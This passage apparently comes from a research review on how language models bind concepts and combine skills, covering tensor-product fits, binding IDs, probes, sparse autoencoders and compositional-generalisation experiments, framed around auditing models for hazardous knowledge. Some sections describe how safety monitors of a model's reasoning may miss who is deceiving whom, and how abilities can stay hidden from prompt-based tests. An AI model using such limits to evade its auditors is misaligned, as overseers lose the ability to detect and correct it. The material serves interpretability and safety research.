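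Undoing the mixing is not always possible. In one of Zhang and McCoy's experiments, the table has 4,096 entries and the network's representation has 256 numbers, so no linear probe could recover every conceivable table. However, that network handled only sequences of six symbols from a vocabulary of 20, which gives 120 filler-role pairs, and 256 numbers can in principle keep those pairs apart.

Finding the roles may be harder. In "the thief gets a warning from the nurse", the thief is the grammatical subject but the nurse is the agent, and a model might organise its representation around either kind of role. Even a short string allows several role schemes. Smolensky describes the string "aba" as an a in first position, a b in second and an a in third, and also as a set of letters with particular neighbours, such as a b between two a's. An auditor who looks for positions in a model that uses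 neighbours will get meaningless readings. The neighbour scheme also gives "aaa" and "aaaa" the same description, so an auditor could not tell them apart by unbinding.

Suppose the auditor does know the roles and is looking for one combination, with the nurse as agent and the thief as patient. A linear probe can add the two relevant entries of the table and raise an alarm if the sum exceeds 1.5. "The nurse warns the thief" scores 2 and sets off the alarm. A nurse warning another nurse scores only 1, as does a thief warning another thief, and "the thief warns the nurse" scores 0. The same method works for any number of bindings k, with a threshold of k − 0.5. The margin stays at 0.5 while the noise from the separate readings adds up, so long combinations are harder to detect reliably.

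Other hazards depend on a match. In the earlier example about Dr Hale, the two facts were dangerous together because they concerned the same door, and the colour of the door made no difference. Suppose that there are two doors, one green and one red, and that the people behind exactly one of them are away. The representation binds one door to the role "Hale's door" and one to the role "door of the people who are away":

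| Hale's door | Door of the people who are away | Is Hale's house empty? |
|---|---|---|
| green | green | yes |
| red | red | yes |
| green | red | no |
| red | green | no |

No linear probe can separate the first two cases from the last two. The representations of the two dangerous cases add up to the same total as those of the two harmless cases, because each pair contains each door once in each role. A linear probe's scores must therefore add up to the same total for both pairs, so it cannot put both dangerous cases above a threshold and both harmless cases below it. This is the exclusive-or problem, named after the condition that exactly one of two statements is true. It applies to detecting matches as well as mismatches, because reversing the sign of a probe that detects one would make it detect the other.

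Smolensky noted that the strings ax, bx, ay and by share so many bindings that no choice of vectors makes their representations linearly independent. Together, ax and by contain the same bindings as ay and bx, so the representations of each pair add up to the same vector. This limit comes from adding the bindings together, so it applies to Plate's scheme as well as to tensor products.

The auditor can get around this by using one probe for green with green and another for red with red, and raising an alarm if either fires, but a hundred doors would need a hundred probes. A simpler method is to unbind both roles and take the dot product of the results. If the door vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, this gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, however many doors there are. This method is not a linear probe, because it multiplies two readings together, but it is easy to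 compute. The model may also have made the comparison itself. If a later layer contains a feature for "Hale's house is empty", a linear probe can read it directly.

All these methods require the auditor to know what to look for. An auditor who suspects that the two doors matter can compare them with one multiplication. Without that suspicion, an auditor faced with a hundred roles would have to try 4,950 pairs, and on finding a match would still need to know that an empty house is a hazard. Working out which combination to look for is therefore often harder than the calculation, which may be simple.

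Unbinding also helps little when the meaning of the whole does not come from its parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn gave the example of "kicked the bucket", an idiom whose meaning nobody can work out from "kicked" and "bucket". The TwoHamsters picture of a Black man and cotton is similar, because even a perfect record of its bindings would not contain the racist trope.

### Attention as approximate binding

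Smolensky and Plate worked decades before the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Dhayalkar (2026) argues in *Attention as Binding* that attention, the transformer's central operation, can be understood as an approximate form of the same algebra.

Attention brings information from other tokens to the current one. The model computes three vectors for each token, called the query, key and value. It compares the current token's query q with the key kⱼ of each available token, converts the results into weights αⱼ that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted sum of the values, Σ αⱼvⱼ. In Dhayalkar's interpretation, the keys serve as roles and the values as fillers, and the query unbinds the needed filler. In this interpretation, the running total to which each layer adds its output holds many bound pairs at once.

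The algebra supports this comparison up to a point. If the weights were simply the dot products of the query with the keys, the output would be

Σ (q·kⱼ) vⱼ = (Σ vⱼ ⊗ kⱼ) q

which is Smolensky's sum of outer products, with q as the unbinding vector. Real attention divides the dot products by a constant and passes them through an exponential function, which exaggerates the differences between them. For example, suppose that the nurse token has the key (1, 0) and the thief token has the key (0, 1). The query (1, 0) then puts 67% of the weight on the nurse and 33% on the thief, while a query ten times as long puts 99.9% on the nurse. Attention can therefore retrieve one filler cleanly or return a blend of several, depending on the queries and keys that the model has learned to produce.

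Dhayalkar expects the comparison to hold best when the keys are nearly at right angles and each query attends to only a few tokens. Real models often don't meet these conditions. Their keys overlap, their attention may spread over many tokens, and one attention head (one of several copies of the operation that run side by side) may do several jobs. Storage also differs, because attention keeps a separate key and value for each token and adds the values only after weighting them, whereas Plate's scheme adds all the pairs first and has to separate them afterwards. The noise in Plate's scheme is therefore a closer analogy for the running total than for attention.

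Dhayalkar calls the paper a "conceptual synthesis", and its account of attention is an interpretation of how transformers work, not an experimental finding. Dhayalkar attributes models' tendency to mix up variables to interference between bindings. But a model that had never learned to bind variables would also mix them up, so these mistakes are not evidence for this account in particular.

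## What inspection of trained models shows

A language model learns its representations by predicting text, without being told to store sentences as tensor products. Each representation is a long list of unlabeled numbers. To test whether these numbers encode fillers and roles, researchers fit Smolensky's formula to the representations in a trained model and measure the error.

### Fitting the formula to frozen models

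Zhang and McCoy froze each network's weights and recorded its representation of every input. They then trained a much simpler model to reproduce those representations. This model could only add up one fixed contribution for each filler-role pair and then mix, rescale and shift the total.

Zhang and McCoy began with six small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and had learned to copy or reverse sequences of six symbols. The formula accounted for 94% of the variation in these networks' representations (R² = 0.94). When they fed the formula's approximation, instead of the real representation, to the half of the network that produces the output, the output was still correct 99.97% of the time. The 6% that the formula missed therefore hardly mattered for the task.

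Zhang and McCoy next tested six large models on the template sentences about actors and chefs. R² was above 0.90 for three embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector for uses such as search. It was above 0.60 for three language models, Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B. For these, they used the representation of the full stop, which can draw on the whole sentence before it. They suggest that the fit was worse for the language models because these models were not trained to summarise a sentence in its full stop.

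The formula misses up to 40% of the variation in the language models, and the missing part probably depends on which words occur together. The sentences differ only in their subject, verb and object, so any difference between two representations comes from those three words. A sum of separate bindings cannot represent information about combinations, such as anything a model stores about a nurse and a thief together but not about either alone. The other possible explanation is that the fitting procedure stopped short of the best fit.

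McCoy and colleagues applied the same method to whole inputs. They gave GPT-OSS six tasks, including arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short programs and turning active sentences into passive ones. In each of 25 layers, they replaced the model's representations of the input with approximations from the formula. With the best set of roles, accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of its normal level on every task.

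They also edited the bindings. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the word "polite" describes the object. To move it to the subject, they subtracted one binding and added another:

h′ = h − W vec(polite ⊗ object adjective) + W vec(polite ⊗ subject adjective)

GPT-OSS should then respond as if its input had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Edits that moved adjectives in this way worked 98% of the time, and the average over 31 kinds of edit was 90%. This is the best evidence for the first step of the compositional argument, because the output changed to match the new binding even though the words stayed the same.

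When the researchers swapped one word for another, editing only that word's own token was nearly enough. When they moved a word to a new position in the structure, editing only its own token worked much less well. GPT-OSS therefore seems to store a word's identity mostly in its own token and the structure across many tokens. A probe that reads a single token might easily detect "polite" but still be poor at identifying who is polite.

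All of this could still be true of a model that had a separate, unrelated vector for every pairing of word and slot, the possibility that Fodor and Pylyshyn rejected as an explanation of thought. McCoy and colleagues tested for it by withholding some pairs when they fitted the formula. For example, they might fit it without any case of "scientist" as a subject, then use it to predict how the network represents that pair. If the network stored pairs as unrelated units, the best strategy would be to guess which leftover word belongs in which leftover slot. That succeeds once in n! attempts for n withheld pairs, or one time in six for three pairs. The fits did substantially better than this for lists and sentences in language models, and for every combination of small network and task except one.

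However, the researchers withheld these pairs only from the fit, not from the networks' training. The language models' training text surely included descriptions of scientists doing things. The result shows that the models store familiar pairs systematically, which would help them form unfamiliar ones, but it doesn't show whether they can.

### Probes, patches and sparse autoencoders

Zhang and McCoy argue that several common tools for inspecting models work because of this one structure. The linear probes they derived from the fitted vectors were about as accurate as probes trained in the usual way, and failed in the same places. These failures show that a linear probe can miss a binding that the network uses. In two of the three types of small network, both kinds of probe did badly at some positions in the sequence, even though the formula captured enough for the network to produce perfect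 output.

Activation patching, another of these tools, copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another to find out what that part controls. Suppose a model must continue the text "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the". A researcher replaces one token's representation with its counterpart from a sentence about a linguist. If the model now answers "linguist", the representation carried the identity of the subject. Zhang and McCoy calculated the patch instead of taking it from a second run, by exchanging the actor for the linguist in the subject role. The calculated patches had almost the same effects as real ones across layers and tokens, with a correlation above 0.999 in all three language models.

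Both methods require the researcher to know what to look for. A sparse autoencoder does not. It is a small network that converts a representation h into a long list of feature values z and then tries to rebuild h from them:

z = σ(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

The function σ sets most values to zero, for example by keeping only the k largest. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction from a few active features, and each column of W₂ becomes the direction of one feature. Researchers name a feature by reading the texts that activate it. McCoy and colleagues mention an analysis that found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers strengthened this feature, the model could hardly write about anything else.

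Feature reviews often rely on sparse autoencoders, which have known faults. Barez and colleagues list features that never activate, duplicate features, features that split or absorb one another, and features that change when training starts from different random numbers. Absorption makes review harder because a general feature such as "animal" may not activate for dogs when a more specific "dog" feature covers them.

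Zhang and McCoy built sparse autoencoders directly from their fitted vectors, with one feature for each filler-role pair, such as "actor as subject". These autoencoders reconstructed the representations with an average R² of 0.96. The researchers measured how often a feature was more active when its pair was present than when it was absent. The constructed autoencoders scored between 95% and almost 100%, compared with 73% to 98% for ordinary ones that kept the k largest values. The comparison is uneven because the researchers had specified which pairs the constructed autoencoders would represent.

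The formula is useful to a reviewer because it shows how features are related. An ordinary autoencoder lists "actor as subject" and "actor as object" as separate entries, with nothing to show that they share the filler "actor". If its training texts never contained a thief as the subject, it probably has no feature for that pair, but a reviewer could use the formula to calculate one from the vectors for "thief" and "subject".

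### How models match things up

Grammatical roles alone are not enough for binding. In "Pete loves jam and Ann loves pie", both people are subjects and both foods are objects, so to answer "Who loves pie?", a model also has to keep track of which person goes with which food.

Feng and Steinhardt, in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), proposed that models keep track of which things go together using vectors called binding IDs. Pete and jam share one ID, and Ann and pie share another. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found a small subspace of the representations that mainly encodes order and determines which things the model treats as bound. The binding IDs therefore seem to represent something like "first pair" and "second pair".

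Position turned out to be only part of the answer. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on two binding tasks, and two of those models on ten tasks. They used pairs of texts like these:

- Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
- Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

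They copied the representation of the last token from the second text into the model's run on the first. The model's new answer reveals what kind of information that representation carried:

| Mechanism | What the copied representation carries | Answer from the first text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | the second pair | jam |
| Lexical | the pair that contains Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | a pointer to the word "pie" | pie |

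When the text contained 20 groups, the positional mechanism controlled the answer for groups at the beginning and the end. For groups in the middle, it explained only about 20% of the model's behaviour, and many of the other answers came from neighbouring groups. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms partly compensated for this. Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined all three mechanisms in a simple model that predicted the language models' next-token probabilities with 95% agreement.

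The reflexive mechanism, which points to the answer itself, exists because attention in these models covers only the current and earlier words. In "Tim loves tea", "Tim" comes before "tea", so the representation of "Tim" cannot contain anything about tea. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model has to find Tim in an earlier step and pass on a pointer to him.

These results support the claim that models bind parts, but the binding is less regular than a tensor product with a fixed set of roles. An auditor who had learned to read positional markers in short texts would probably misread the bindings in the middle of a long one.

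Models may also bind pieces of information late. In some tests, a model reads about objects being moved between boxes and must then say what one box contains. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports that models tend to gather the relevant information about a box when they reach the question, instead of updating a complete picture as they read. An auditor who inspected the representations before the question arrived might find all the parts but not the combination, because the model had not yet formed it.

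### Reading the bindings

Feng and colleagues built on the work on binding IDs to develop propositional probes, which are designed to extract whole statements from a model's representations. Ordinary probes first identify the content at each token, such as an occupation, a country or a gender. A second step compares the tokens' binding information to determine which belong together. The output is a list of propositions, such as "the nurse lives in Singapore", where ordinary probes would give only "nurse" and "Singapore".

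One test uses short texts that either match or contradict a stereotype. For example, a text might say that a nurse lives in Singapore, a CEO lives in Canada and the person living in Canada is female. The correct reading binds "female" to the CEO, but a probe that had only learned which words tend to go together might predict the nurse. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) describes a newer method that predicts the correct person with 95% accuracy when the text matches the stereotype and 94% when it does not. The small difference suggests that the method detects the binding and not the stereotype. The setting is easy, though, because each text has only a few short sentences and the list of attributes is known.

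Other monitoring methods may discard the bindings between concepts. Gurnee and colleagues identified a part of a model's representation, which they call a workspace, that researchers can translate into words. It accounts for only 6–7% of the variation in the representation. They proposed using it to monitor a model's reasoning before the model writes anything, but left open whether it records how the concepts relate. This matters for safety because the same concepts are involved when a model intends to deceive its user and when a user intends to deceive the model.

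Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, tested this on Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT. They wrote groups of sentences that varied whether the same person was the agent or the patient, whether that person came first or second, and which grammatical construction was used. They trained probes to read the person's role and tested them on pairs of people not seen in training. Probes on the full representation were almost always right, but probes on the workspace did worse than probes on a random part of the representation of the same size as the workspace. To check that the linear probes weren't too weak, they also tried probes that can multiply entries together, as reading a tensor product may require.

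Removing the workspace damaged binding in Gemma-3-27B-IT but did not specifically damage it in the other two models. On this evidence, a monitor that reads the workspace could detect "model", "user" and "deceive" but miss who is deceiving whom, even though that information is elsewhere in the same representation. An auditor with access to the full representation could avoid this failure by reading more than the workspace.

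### Answers without a visible middle step

Binding puts parts side by side, while a two-hop question chains two operations. For example, the birth year of a film's director is g(f(x)), where x is the film, f gives a film's director and g gives a person's birth year.

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, looked for the middle step of chained tasks inside Llama 3 (3B) and several other models. They used the logit lens, which converts the representation at each layer into the words the model would favour if it had to answer at that point. The 18 tasks included facts, arithmetic and translation. Models often failed at the chain even when they could do each step alone, but Khandelwal and Pavlick concentrated on the cases that succeeded.

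The middle step was clear on some tasks. When asked for the Spanish antonym of an English word, for example, the model first produced a representation of the English antonym and then translated it. On the film task, however, it gave correct birth years with no detectable trace of the director. In 82% of examples, the signal for the middle step was either very weak or strong. The presence of a middle step was only weakly related to accuracy on a task (r² = 0.22).

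Khandelwal and Pavlick measured how well a single fixed shift could turn the input's vector into the final answer's vector. The better this worked, the less evidence they found of a middle step (r² = 0.65). They suggest that a model learns some combinations as single units during training, so that it can go directly from film to year, but assembles others from their parts.

An auditor's monitor that checks only for the middle step, such as the name of a dangerous intermediate product, would miss a model that skips it. But to go directly from question to answer, a model presumably must have learned that particular association in training. For combinations that are new to the model, Khandelwal and Pavlick expect the route with a middle step, which is more likely to be detectable, to work better, but they did not test this. The logit lens also finds only information that lies in the directions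 the model uses for output words, so it could miss a director stored in some other form, although a second decoding method gave similar results.

### Predicting which combinations fail

So far, auditors have been able to learn about a combination only by giving it to the model. Lu and colleagues try to predict from the parts alone which combinations a model will fail on, a task they call Adversarial Concept Search.

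Their explanation begins with superposition. In theory, a model can recover the few active features exactly despite their overlap, provided that there is no noise. With noise, features that point in similar directions become hard to tell apart. Lu and colleagues therefore expect a model to fail when the concepts in a task overlap, and they measure the overlap with a score for compositional interference:

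CI = max over i of (1/n) Σ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|, summing over all j ≠ i

Here a₁ to aₙ are the directions involved in the task, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two of them. Each direction has a total, which is the sum of its absolute cosines with the others, and the score is the largest total divided by n. For example, if the absolute cosines for the command "jump left twice" are 0.1 between "jump" and "left", 0.2 between "jump" and "twice", and 0.6 between "left" and "twice", the totals are 0.3 for "jump", 0.7 for "left" and 0.8 for "twice". The score is 0.8 divided by three, or about 0.27. For two concepts with one direction each, the score is half the absolute cosine.

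In language models, raw representations cluster by features of the prompt, such as its general type, and this clustering can obscure the angles between the concepts. Lu and colleagues therefore subtract each cluster's average before computing the score.

Researchers tested the score in three settings. The first was SCAN, where they could control the training data. They trained small transformers of four sizes and took the direction of "jump" from its average representation across many commands. Every model that got between 20% and 99% of unfamiliar commands right failed more often on commands with high interference, and ranking commands by interference predicted these failures significantly better than a random order. The effect remained after they checked for other explanations, such as command length.

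The second setting was two-hop questions, with Llama-3.2-3B, OLMo-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. For "birth year of the author of 1984", the researchers took one vector from the question about the author of 1984 and another from the question about George Orwell's birth year. They used only examples in which the model could answer both, so any failure was a failure to combine the two facts. Across groups of questions with similar interference scores, the correlation between score and accuracy was −0.855 for Llama-3.2-3B. Grouping averages out differences between individual questions, so the score would predict the outcome of a single question much less well.

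In the third setting, Lu and colleagues treated a factual question in another language as a combination of a fact and a language. They represented the fact by its English version and the language by a set of directions extracted from 1,200 passages. The score predicted failures better than the baseline in every language for two Llama models, and in every language except Chinese for Qwen2.5-14B. They suggest that Qwen learned so much from Chinese text that it may store facts in Chinese directly and have nothing to combine.

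Another predictor, from *Representational Homomorphism Error Predicts Compositional Generalization In Language Models*, accounts for 73% of the variation in accuracy on tasks similar to SCAN. It measures how far a model's representations depart from the structure of the expressions they stand for, so researchers must run the model on composed expressions. The interference score requires only the parts, which makes it better suited to searching a large number of combinations.

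An auditor could use the cosine score to rank combinations that nobody has tested. Lu and colleagues look for combinations a model fails on, so an auditor would reverse their ranking to look for those it can manage. Computing the cosine for all 50 million pairs of 10,000 concepts takes about 200 billion multiplications if the vectors have 4,000 entries, which a modern graphics processor can do in under a second. Lu and colleagues also used the score to predict accuracy on whole categories, such as national capitals in a given language, so an auditor might compare fields of knowledge before looking at individual facts.

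But the ranking predicts only accuracy, so the auditor would still need to judge separately which combinations are dangerous. "Nurse" and "Tuesday" might have very low interference, and so might two parts of a weapon. The list of combinations the model can manage might also be enormous, since two random directions in 4,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.016. If most pairs of concepts are nearly at right angles, the score can remove only a few from the auditor's list.

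High interference is not reassuring either. Lu and colleagues measured answers without a chain of thought and left models that reason in writing to future work. A model that fails to combine two facts in one pass might succeed by writing down the first. Further training could also move the directions apart. For two-hop questions, the method requires someone to write the second question, which names the link between the facts (here, George Orwell), so an auditor who didn't know what connected two dangerous facts could not compute the score that way.

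### A certificate of accuracy

In a paper at ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference, Karuturi and colleagues derive a "certifiable safety radius" from single concepts. This guarantee is stronger than a ranking, and it depends on how faithfully the model mirrors the structure of the task when it combines concepts.

This assumes that the task has a true structure to mirror. SCAN has one, because its designers wrote rules that determine the correct output for every command. It is much less clear what the corresponding rules would be for laboratory work or computer intrusion, where experts disagree and part of the skill is knowing when a rule doesn't apply.

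"Safety" here means accuracy, which a related paper by two of the same researchers makes more explicit. In *Circuit Modularity Predicts Compositional Generalization*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use activation patching to score how consistently a model's internal state responds when one part of an input changes. They prove that if a model scores at least M₀, the additional accuracy it loses on new combinations is at most proportional to 1 − M₀, apart from statistical terms.

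A developer worried about hazardous combinations needs an upper limit on how well a model can do, but this bound gives only a lower limit. A low score would not supply an upper limit, because a model may succeed even without a guarantee that it will.

### Simple sentences and chosen roles

Most of the evidence for binding comes from sentences that researchers built from templates. Zhang and McCoy chose a fixed structure so that they would know which concepts to expect. McCoy and colleagues also tried more varied sentences, with subordinate clauses, passives and conjunctions, in seven language models. They trained a decoder to reconstruct each sentence from the model's representation of its full stop. The decoder was always right for simple sentences, and it typically reproduced more than half of the complex ones word for word.

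The decoder did better on complex sentences when McCoy and colleagues gave it their approximation instead of the model's real representation. They conclude that the models contain an imperfect version of the structure, which the formula corrects. If so, an auditor working with ordinary documents will find noisier bindings than the results on templates suggest.

The researchers also chose the roles, and a poor choice can hide structure that is there. In networks that reverse a list, roles that count positions from the left fitted poorly, while roles that count from both ends fitted almost perfectly. In the complex sentences, word-order positions fitted the representations of the full stops better than grammatical roles did, so an auditor who looked only for subjects and objects would have underestimated what those representations contained.

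A good fit doesn't show which roles a network uses. McCoy and colleagues point out that roles that mark position from both ends can perfectly describe a network that tracks position only from the left, because they include position from the left. The fit shows that the formula captures the information in the network, but the formula may also contain distinctions that the network doesn't make. A network may also keep only the structure that its task requires. When McCoy and colleagues trained networks to put letters in alphabetical order, a description with no positions fitted well.

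Grammar and word order give researchers a short list of candidate roles. That list does not include the roles that matter for a hazard, such as what a substance does in a reaction or what a command does to a computer, so an expert in the field would have to propose them. An earlier version of the method learned its roles, but McCoy and colleagues chose theirs by hand to avoid the complications of learning them automatically. Even with hand-picked roles, their analysis of GPT-OSS on six simple tasks took more than 3,000 hours of computation on advanced graphics processors.

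## Experiments on combining skills

Researchers test whether models can combine what they have learned in new ways by withholding some combinations from training. Most of these experiments have used skills that are easy to score.

### SCAN and Skill-Mix

In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2018) introduced SCAN, an artificial command language, to test whether neural networks can combine what they have learned in new ways. It has 20,910 commands, each with one correct sequence of actions. For example, "jump twice after walk left" means turn left, walk, jump, jump. Recurrent networks trained on a random 80% of the commands carried out 99.8% of the rest correctly. However, with a random split, the training set contains commands very similar to almost every test command. In a stricter test, the networks were trained on "jump" by itself and on all the commands that did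 not contain "jump", such as "walk twice". The best network correctly carried out only 1.2% of the commands that combined "jump" with other words. In another test, on commands that required longer action sequences than any in training, the best result was 20.8%.

Researchers have since solved most of SCAN. *Least-to-Most Prompting* (Zhou et al., 2023) had a large language model break each command into shorter ones and translate those in turn. With 14 worked examples in its prompt, the model got over 99% of the long commands right, compared with 16% for ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. In the same year, Lake and Baroni trained a small transformer on many miniature languages, each with different word meanings, so it had to work out new rules from a few examples every time. It got fewer than 1% of commands wrong in several SCAN tests.

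This kind of training can leave odd gaps in a network's abilities. *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (2026) describes a test with two rules, one that reversed its inputs and one that kept them in order. The networks reproduced every example in the prompt. But on combinations of the two rules that the examples did not show, a transformer was right 84–87% of the time if the reversing rule came first in a hidden list of rules, and only 5–12% of the time if it came second.

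Withholding combinations of skills from a large language model's training data is impractical, so *Skill-Mix* (Yu and colleagues, 2023) used more combinations than could all have appeared there. It drew several skills, such as metaphor or self-serving bias, at random from a list of 101, along with one of 100 topics, and asked a model for a short text on the topic that used all the skills. With five skills, there are about 7.9 billion possible combinations of skills and topic. GPT-4 did reasonably well with five. Zhao and colleagues (2024) then gave smaller models extra training on texts that combined two or three skills, and found that the models got better at combining four and five. The models also improved on skills that the researchers had left out of the extra training.

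In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) offered an explanation of why larger models should handle larger sets of skills. They assume that each piece of text draws on k skills chosen at random. Suppose a model fails to understand a fraction θ of these pieces. Two pieces joined together draw on 2k skills, and the model fails on the joined text only if it fails on at least one of the two pieces, so its failure rate is at most 2θ. A larger model that halves θ therefore does at least as well on sets of 2k skills as the smaller model did on sets of k. Under the scaling laws they use, halving θ takes roughly a tenfold increase in model size.

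The theory implies that a good model must handle combinations of skills that are absent from its training data. A thousand skills form about 8 trillion sets of five, while a training set of 10 trillion tokens contains only 100 billion passages of 100 tokens. If each passage illustrated a different set, the training data would cover about 1% of them. But the argument is about averages over random sets, so a model could fail on every dangerous combination without noticeably changing the average. Real texts also don't mix skills at random.

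### Drawing a small blue circle

Image generators allow cleaner experiments, because a researcher can create every training picture. Okawa and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, used pictures of simple objects that came in two shapes, two colours and two sizes, making eight kinds. They trained models on one kind and the three kinds that differ from it in a single attribute, and withheld the other four. The models learned to draw those four too, mastering the three kinds that differ from the first in two attributes before the one that differs in all three.

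In a later study, *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained models on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, with 2,048 images of each, and then asked for small blue circles. At first the models drew something close to a kind they had seen, with either the size or the color wrong. They learned an attribute sooner if it made a bigger difference to the training images, for example if the red and blue contrasted more strongly. With enough training, they drew small blue circles.

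In experiments by Park, Okawa and colleagues, image models became able to draw a small blue circle well before they would do so when prompted. For part of the training, the prompt failed, but the models produced the circle when the researchers adjusted their internal representations directly. An auditor who only typed prompts during that period would have concluded that the ability was missing. The researchers suggest that generative models in general may have such hidden abilities, though their experiments used tiny images and very few concepts. A failed prompt is therefore weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability than it appears, especially if the model will be trained further.

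### Why a gradual improvement can look sudden

Okawa and colleagues noticed that success on the withheld objects rose abruptly even though the models learned each attribute gradually. A picture counts as a small blue circle only if the size, colour and shape are all right. If the steps of a task are independent, the probability of completing the whole task is the product of the probabilities of the steps:

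P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

With many steps, a small improvement in each one makes a very large difference. The table gives the result for 32 equally difficult steps, about the length of some simulated cyber attacks:

| Success at each step | Success at all 32 steps, if independent | Possible range if not independent |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 0–90% |
| 97% | 38% | 4–97% |
| 99% | 72% | 68–99% |

A developer who tested only the whole task might see almost no success for several generations of models, and then a seemingly sudden new ability. Testing the steps separately would give some warning, as long as the developer also calculated what the results implied for success on the whole task.

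The last column follows from a bound in *Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which does not assume that steps fail independently. If an error in any step spoils the result, the overall failure rate is at least the failure rate of the worst step and at most the sum of all the steps' failure rates. The success rate is therefore highest when errors tend to occur on the same attempts, and lowest when each error occurs on a different attempt.

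Steps in real tasks often depend on one another. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models sequences of insertions into lists and trees, and observed that one early mistake can corrupt every later operation. A mistake may also make the next step's input unlike anything the model has practised on.

The product rule also assumes that the model attempts every step in the right order. Much of the disagreement about combining skills concerns how a model learns to do that.

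### Can reinforcement learning teach composition?

Developers usually train a language model to predict text and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a question several times and becomes more likely to produce the kinds of answers that earn a reward. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable.

To settle the question, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names such as "func_16". If f reverses a string and g doubles each letter, then g(f("cat")) is "ttaacc". They first taught each function separately to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They gave the model the definitions while it produced worked answers, then removed the definitions and trained it on the answers that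 were correct. After that, they gave it only the functions' names.

The researchers then divided the functions into two groups. They used one group for reinforcement learning and tested the model on combinations of functions from the other. The reward depended only on the final string.

Practice on single functions raised the model's accuracy on them to about 90%, but its accuracy stayed below 25% on combinations of two and near zero on combinations of three or more. If combining functions only required getting each step right, accuracy would be about 81% for two and 73% for three. Unfamiliar intermediate strings could explain part of the gap, but most failures were more basic, with the model often working out only one of the functions or misunderstanding how they were combined.

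Practice on pairs had a much larger effect. Accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on problems combining three functions and from 1% to 15% on those combining four, although the model had practised on no more than two at a time. The model also stopped ignoring functions altogether, and most of its remaining failures were mistakes within a single function.

Next-token training on the same two-function problems did not have this effect. The researchers collected the model's own correct answers and trained it to reproduce them, a method called rejection fine-tuning. Accuracy on three-function problems improved by less than one percentage point.

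Yuan and colleagues also checked whether reinforcement learning had merely made rare correct answers more common. If so, the original model should catch up with more attempts. It did on easy problems, but on five-function problems the newly trained model's lead grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024.

Most surprisingly, the ability carried over to another task. In Countdown, a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 18 from 3, 4 and 6. Practice on combinations of string functions raised accuracy on three-number puzzles from about 17% to 35%, without any reinforcement learning on Countdown. This practice helped only if the model had already learned the basics of Countdown. On four-number puzzles, accuracy reached only about 6%.

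In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) found that reinforcement learning could not teach composition from scratch. They used a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and arithmetic in which numbers wrap around at 11, like hours on a clock. Arbitrary symbols stood for the numbers, so the model could not just rely on ordinary arithmetic. The model first learned two kinds of problem from worked examples: applying a series of operations to a number, and finding the unknown starting number in such a series.

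The researchers then applied reinforcement learning to chains of three to five problems, in which each answer fed into the next. The model improved substantially on these chains if the worked examples had included chains of two problems, but did not improve if they had included no chains. Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge that this finding is in tension with Yuan's result.

### What the two sides agree on

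Both experiments suggest that a model can have the individual skills and still be unable to combine them. *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (2023) had already reported evidence of this. A transformer trained on 30 to 100 compositions of simple functions handled 3,125 new ones almost perfectly, but one trained only on the single functions did not generalise to compositions. *OMEGA* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on two separate mathematical skills usually failed to help with problems that needed both. Yuan and colleagues respond that training on separate skills gives the model no incentive to learn to combine them.

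He and colleagues compared the two kinds of practice using reinforcement learning on Qwen3-4B. Practising single operations did little to improve performance on sequences, while practising sequences also helped with single operations. The difference was greatest when a task branched and the model had to merge the results later. On these tasks, the score of the model that had practised single operations soon fell to almost zero as the problems grew, even though it could do each operation nearly perfectly.

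Training on short compositions can also help models with longer ones outside artificial tasks. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes joining pairs of existing problems so that solving the second requires the answer to the first. Reinforcement learning on these pairs, rather than on the original problems, raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on three-part problems from 40% to 69%.

Models have much the same difficulty combining skills shown through examples in a prompt as combining skills learned in training. According to *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025), a model has to recognise that the task requires combining skills and match each skill to the right step.

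### Why the results differ

The two experiments differ in several ways:

| | Yuan and colleagues | Krishnamurthy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
| Skills | 25 string functions | arithmetic with 11 relabelled numbers |
| Parts per problem in reinforcement learning | 2, or a mix of 1 and 2 | 3 to 5 |
| Questions used | 50,000 | 1,024 |
| Attempts per question | 16 | 8 |
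| Gain without composed examples beforehand | large | none |

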